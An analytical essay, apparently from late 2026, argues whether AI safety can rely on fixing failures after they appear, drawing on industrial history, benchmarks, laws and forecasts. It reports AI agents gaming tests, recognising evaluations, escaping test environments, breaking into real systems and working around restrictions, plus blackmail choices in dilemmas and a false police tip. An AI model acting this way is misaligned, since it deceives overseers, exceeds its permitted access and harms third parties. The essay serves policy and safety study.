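| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Gray Swan dates Gemini 4 Neon only a day after GPT-6.2 Astra, but Gemini's rate is ten times as high. British and American boilers in 1905 differed in much the same way. Models of the same age should have similar rates if the maturity of the technology set them, so a company can evidently build an agent that rarely cheats on this test without waiting for AI to stop improving.

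Companies with high rates didn't necessarily choose them. The three Google models in the table have rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's attitude to safety explains only part of the difference. A weaker model may cheat more because it can't do the task honestly. Some companies may not know how the leaders achieved their low rates, since AI firms share less about their training than ICI shared about its accidents. If GPT-6.2 Astra often recognises tests, its 0.8% rate probably understates how often it would cheat outside them.

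Whether a model is open or closed doesn't explain the spread either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, notes that several open models were among the worst, but closed models had the two highest rates.

Companies have an unusually strong commercial reason to reduce this kind of misbehaviour. A customer who pays for an agent to fix a program gets nothing if the agent only fools the tests. Honest agents are both safer and more productive, as automatic couplers were on railways. Blocking dangerous requests doesn't give most customers a similar benefit, and it sometimes hinders legitimate research. I therefore expect cheating on everyday tasks to fall faster than misuse, though the tracker is too new to show a trend in either.

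### Whether safety tests measure safety

Some apparent safety gains may actually be capability gains. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of many capability tests into one general score for each of dozens of models. They then checked how closely results on standard safety tests followed that score, and many followed it closely. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions partly measures how much the model knows. A company could report progress on such a test without having done any safety work, which the paper calls safetywashing.

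This finding may mean that growth brings some kinds of safety with it, as stronger metal airframes made aircraft both faster and safer. A model that understands a request better, for example, will make fewer harmful mistakes. Or the tests may leave out what matters most, such as how a capable model behaves when it could succeed by cheating.

Later evidence suggests that the answer differs between kinds of safety. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Gray Swan's cheating results vary greatly even among recent frontier models. By Lindsey's account, capability seems to have made monitoring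 harder.

Average scores can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Most of the wrong answers involved looking at images, where more reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how well it can be relied on to perform. Reliability matters more for safety, since an agent that repeats a task thousands of times will run into nearly all of its rare failures.

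### The incidents of 2026

Organised safety work on AI began early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) described reward hacking six years before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public. AI is therefore an exception to the weak form of the claim, as are commercial flying and recombinant DNA. Many specific precautions still came only after something had gone wrong, as happened in the summer of 2026.

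In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another model, which staff had been using for long tasks and which failed in new ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests, which is fly-fix-fly with a small group of users.

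On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside contractor had mistakenly connected the supposedly sealed tests to the internet. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test, which deliberately gave it internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents using OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in British tests.

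Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models reasoned towards conclusions that suited the task, and they were willing to do harm to complete it. Like the fault in the DC-10's cargo door, both faults were already known but had not been fixed. Anthropic had described them in documents about earlier models.

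By September Anthropic had found a fourth break-in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had discounted evidence that the setting was real. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. In October *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access in all its internal tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

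These reports are good evidence that AI companies now investigate and publish near misses, as airlines have done through NASA since 1976. It is hard to tell from them whether incidents are becoming more common, because companies were also testing stronger models, running more agents and searching old records more carefully during the same period.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI slowed down twice. The first time, in August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting those rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many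 of the dangers were still theoretical.

Anthropic did not pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its protections held. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing more capable models.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

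For those decisions OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writers might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, list the barriers that prevent it, and report what happened when testers tried to get through each one. Reviewers can then challenge individual steps. Safety cases resemble the American military's rule that an official must formally accept the remaining risk, and they share its weakness of covering only the dangers people thought of. OpenAI's reviewers also judge their own employer's models.

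These pauses lasted two weeks or less, too short to count as a plateau, but they gave staff time to fix known problems, as Microsoft's halt did in 2002. The pauses may not have been enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had found the stronger models hard to contain or control. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

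Employees who speak to reporters may not be typical, and Axios did not publish a survey. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and most of the published safety results above cover models already on sale. If the newest internal models are less safe than the public ones, those results make AI's record look better than it is.

### State laws

American states have started to write some of this into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. By May, OpenAI had a framework ready that it wrote to match both this law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

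According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. For liability to work as it did for railways and factories, a failure has to cost a company enough to notice, and this fine is too small. Illinois goes furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state's law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

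These laws came while capability was growing quickly and before any AI disaster on the scale of the elixir or Bhopal, but they impose fairly light duties. They mostly require companies to disclose their own standards and report failures, whereas the 1938 drug law required evidence of safety before a sale. The audits could become more important, depending on what the auditors may inspect and who pays them (a weakness of the 1838 steamboat inspections).

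### How much research goes into safety

The best available estimate, now old, is that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 (*The state of global AI safety research*, 2024). The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period, but other AI research also grew quickly.

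The observatory's estimate depends on what counts as safety, and because it counts articles, it misses work that companies don't publish. It could be too low for the companies that build frontier models, which do much of their safety work through training and testing that use a lot of computing power but produce few papers. But in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling very advanced AI, and Fortune reported the next year that the team had never received it. The Next Web gives the same percentage for the computing power used by OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026, but this is part of running its systems, and counting it as research would overstate the share of research devoted to safety.

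AI systems may soon do much of this research, in which case the number of human papers will matter less. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on other models. It improved the scores for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including deception and privacy violations, without making the models less capable. Safety work that AI can do would grow along with capability. But Claude was trying to improve scores on public benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues had shown three months earlier how a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere.

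## Must AI break the pattern

Some prominent people expect engineers to make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, by building it first and then fixing whatever goes wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, almost two decades before the first turbojet flight. He expects engineers to refine AI step by step, and thinks mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

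In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun imagined someone in 1960 putting a thousand people in an untested jet and flying it across the Atlantic. He thinks a superintelligence that escapes control as soon as someone turns it on is just as unrealistic. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and TIME's editors added that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. His view seems to have changed little since Muehlhauser (2016) quoted him in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* as saying any such danger was at least a few decades away.

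LeCun's comparison depends on engineers having no design to study. That is harder to argue in late 2026, when companies have models that solve famous mathematical problems and break out of test environments. But LeCun also thinks superhuman AI will need a different design from today's language models. If he is right, some of today's safety research will be wasted.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the same example in a 2016 interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. He said that "people developed planes first and then took care of flight safety", and that nobody would have built a plane if people had focused on safety first. The Wright brothers don't fit this account well, because they worked on control first. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes him as saying that machines should keep serving people "unless we really mess something up". He has since become more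 cautious, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that his company would have to be careful about what it released as open source.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful argument for waiting. He says people who try to control a machine long before it exists will probably waste much of their effort, because they don't know what it will look like. Later researchers will know more and have more resources. In his 2017 essay *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson accepted that early work makes sense in one case, where a single AI could improve so suddenly that it overtook the rest of the world, but he considered this unlikely.

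Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected slow adoption to leave time for safety engineering. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting organisations to use those products all take time. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and thought people could stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

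They have since narrowed this claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the original framework only until some sharp break, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents inside AI companies, where staff use the newest models first.

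### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explains in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) why trial and error might not work for AI. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. This fails if they can't see what goes wrong.

Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. They fix some errors, but they also stop the program from reporting others, and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks companies do something similar when they train an AI on people's approval of its answers, because the training removes some faults and teaches the model to hide others from the people judging it. Anthropic saw a milder version of this when it trained models on dilemmas like those in its test.

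Other faults take too long to appear in testing. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but a short laboratory test could not have shown how it would harm people over decades. American drivers used it from the 1920s until the 1990s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. At some point they will run one that could, and their safety methods will have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

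Their argument can hold even if researchers learn a lot from weaker systems, as long as the last step differs from the earlier ones in some way that matters. Space probes often work, and missile engineers also had to manage with few tests. But those engineers understood the physics of their machines much better than anyone understands a frontier model, and several missiles blew up before the method matured.

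A machine may also behave well only while people are testing it. A boiler has no way to detect a pressure test, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed their tests for years, until researchers measured the exhaust during normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently in emissions tests, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. GPT-6.2 Astra already shows more signs of recognising tests. Watching models during ordinary use should help, as it did with the cars, but it won't catch a model that misbehaves only in a rare situation that hasn't come up yet.

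### Whether small failures are enough

AI failures are already common, and developers can see and learn from many of them. Anthropic published its experiments on blackmail in June 2025, and by November it had a model that never chose the harmful option in the same family of dilemmas. The ordinary method of fixing failures after they appear worked quite fast here, at least on the problem that the dilemmas measure.

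*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers engineers who have a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations similar to its training. They might use it to work carefully towards one that accepts correction everywhere. Though sympathetic to this approach, the reply says that building a correctable superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

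Frequent failures improve safety only if someone fixes their causes, and Anthropic had not fixed the known faults behind its break-ins. Other companies and regulators also need to hear about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose.

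In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, says companies will make some safety improvements without outside pressure, because customers want agents that do what they ask. But he argues that markets and public institutions adapt too slowly for these improvements to be enough. Airlines needed about 50 years to cut deaths per passenger kilometre a hundredfold, a fall of about 9% a year. Doing the same in five years would take a fall of 60% a year.

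Barak doesn't expect an AI scientist to solve the problem just in time, either, because he thinks companies will already be using AI agents widely by the time an AI can do expert safety research by itself. That would leave no quiet period for it to finish the work. He would rather companies spend a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety throughout. His argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since he thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence.

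### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, growth might level off only after models have become extremely dangerous. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

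Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after the assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. It forecasts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed the group's dates, and even the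 group's most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% of such a speed-up by November.

One surprising estimate is weak support for such a large change. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later revised to about 75%. But that error isn't a good reason to dismiss METR's assessment, which is evidence about what is already happening at one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though Anthropic said only that it might do so imminently.

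The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple model, not Naam's own, shows what this could mean. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI helps researchers produce a further *r*%, which then produces *r*²%, and so on. The process dies out after a total improvement of 1/(1 − *r*)% if *r* is below 1, and keeps going if *r* is 1 or more. If Naam's estimate is read as an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, self-improvement adds only 11–25% to progress. If Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 is read as the total, *r* is about 0.4, well above Naam's range but too low for an explosion.

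The model assumes *r* stays constant, but better AI models could raise it. Naam also wrote six weeks before METR's assessment, and he based part of his case on the lack of runaway acceleration. His doubts about an explosion remain reasonable, but even a doubling of the pace would leave much less time for repairs.

In a 2026 note, Narayanan gives another reason for doubt. Programmers at many companies now hand most of their coding to AI, but they release products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain necessary for the hard-to-specify parts of research. In the first tests Kapoor and colleagues report, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents doing open-ended research. Narayanan thinks keeping people involved also keeps them in control, and that fully automated AI research could end that control.

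### A condition for waiting

The arguments for and against waiting can fit into one condition. Waiting for failures and then repairing them is tolerable if both of these are true:

1. People can recover from the worst accident that happens before safety matures.
2. The time from a warning to its repair is shorter than the time from that warning to a much stronger system.

A repair counts only when everyone who needs it is using it. In the table below, the repair times are invented, and "much stronger" means able to handle tasks ten times as long. The slower case uses METR's doubling time of 131 days for task length, and the faster case uses half that doubling time.

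| | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | 2 months | 2 months |
| Developing and testing a repair | 5 months | 5 months |
| Getting all developers to adopt it | 3 months | 3 months |
| **From warning to repair** | **10 months** | **10 months** |
| **From warning to a much stronger system** | **14.3 months** | **7.2 months** |
| Growth in task length before the repair is in use | 5 times | 25 times |

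The repair arrives about four months before the much stronger system if growth is slower, and about three months after it if growth is faster. Either way, waiting is tolerable only if people can recover from any accident in the meantime.

AI could speed up repairs as well. Suppose it makes capability research and the first two stages of repair *k* times as fast, while adoption still takes three months. The repair then takes 7/*k* + 3 months and the much stronger system takes 14.3/*k* months. The repair comes first only if *k* is less than about 2.4. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, spans this limit.

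The limit of 2.4 depends on invented numbers, but the underlying problem doesn't. If growth keeps accelerating and adoption doesn't, adoption alone eventually takes too long, however good AI becomes at safety research. Barak gives the example of MD5, a computer security method for checking that data is genuine. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020.

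Real repair times for AI vary enormously. Anthropic took about five months to remove blackmail from its fictional dilemmas, while researchers described reward hacking in 2016 and the best agents still sometimes cheat. (For most of that decade there were no capable agents to repair, so ten years overstates the difficulty.)

People disagree about whether anyone will find and repair AI's faults in time. LeCun thinks people can recover from AI accidents, while Yudkowsky and Soares think one will kill everyone. Hanson expects enough time for repairs unless AI improves very suddenly. Wentworth fears that some faults will give no warning, so nobody will start to repair them. Barak mainly worries that institutions will respond too slowly.

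People have been able to recover from every AI accident so far, but the evidence that they will have enough time to make repairs is weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

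### The older industries' conditions

Safety work in older industries went best when someone who could change the machine also had a strong reason to change it. AI companies can retrain their models, and customers give them a reason to fix agents that cheat. Their reason to prevent rare but very large harms is weaker, because most of the damage would fall on other people. A company that publishes a model's weights also can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

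Some AI failures are easy to see, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. Others may be hard to link to their cause, as lead poisoning was in 1910, when few doctors traced it to a factory. If an agent leaves a subtle flaw in a program and an attacker uses it a year later, the owner may never connect the attack to the agent.

Safety measures that also make agents more useful should spread faster than ones like OpenAI's new monitoring, which takes computing power away from paying customers.

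AI companies can stop their own models, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, but they are competing with one another. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the European market, but that power seems less useful against a model that a company keeps for its own research. The American state laws mostly require disclosure, reporting and audits.

Knowledge is the weakest of these conditions. Researchers can often reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour, but they can't reliably predict what the same model will do in a new situation. Containment could make up for some of this ignorance, as it did for recombinant DNA. But agents got out of several test environments in 2026. Nobody has an equivalent of the bacteria that biologists bred to die outside the laboratory, so a stolen model can run on any sufficiently powerful computers.

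Early losses from AI have been small enough for companies to learn from them. If a later accident could be on the scale of Bhopal, developers will need to find its causes in advance, as missile engineers did, but they understand their systems much less well than those engineers understood missiles.

### Three different policies

People often treat early safety research, slower growth and proof before release as a single proposal, but the case for each is different.

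Early research has the best support and requires the least sacrifice. Safety was about 2% of AI research by the last good count, so tripling it would still leave most researchers free to do other work. Hanson's objection that early researchers will study the wrong problems has some merit, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described reward hacking in 2016, and that problem still matters. Not everyone who favours waiting opposes research. LeCun, for example, has proposed a design with built-in objectives that the AI can't violate.

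Slowing growth makes sense if repairs would otherwise come too late. In the table's faster case, cutting the pace by a little over a quarter would give developers the ten months they need. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or major slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align AI that can replace the companies' own researchers.

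Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting access to AI would gain only a few months, since rivals and publishers of open-weight models catch up quickly. A few months could be enough, as they would be in the table, but only if developers use them to make and spread repairs. A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. The case for slowing therefore depends on how many companies take part and how long repairs take, which nobody has measured well.

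Requiring proof before release is closest to the American drug law of 1938. Testers can run a software agent millions of times without harming a patient, which is an advantage over medicine. By the rule of three, about three million tasks without a serious failure would suggest a true failure rate below one in a million. But this estimate holds only if the test tasks are like real ones and the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use.

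The Roots of Progress warns that a regulator demanding proof of safety could stall AI for decades, as it thinks happened with nuclear power. It prefers a gradual rollout like that of self-driving cars. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restrictions based on harms nobody has demonstrated, which burden the makers of a tool instead of the people who misuse it. These objections are strongest for ordinary products, where a failure is likely to be small and easy to repair.

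A rule about release would also miss much of the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a company can use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it. Narayanan argues that regulating fully automated AI research would be better than limiting computing power. Under such a rule, a company might have to show that it could detect and stop a dangerous model before letting AI design the next one on its own.
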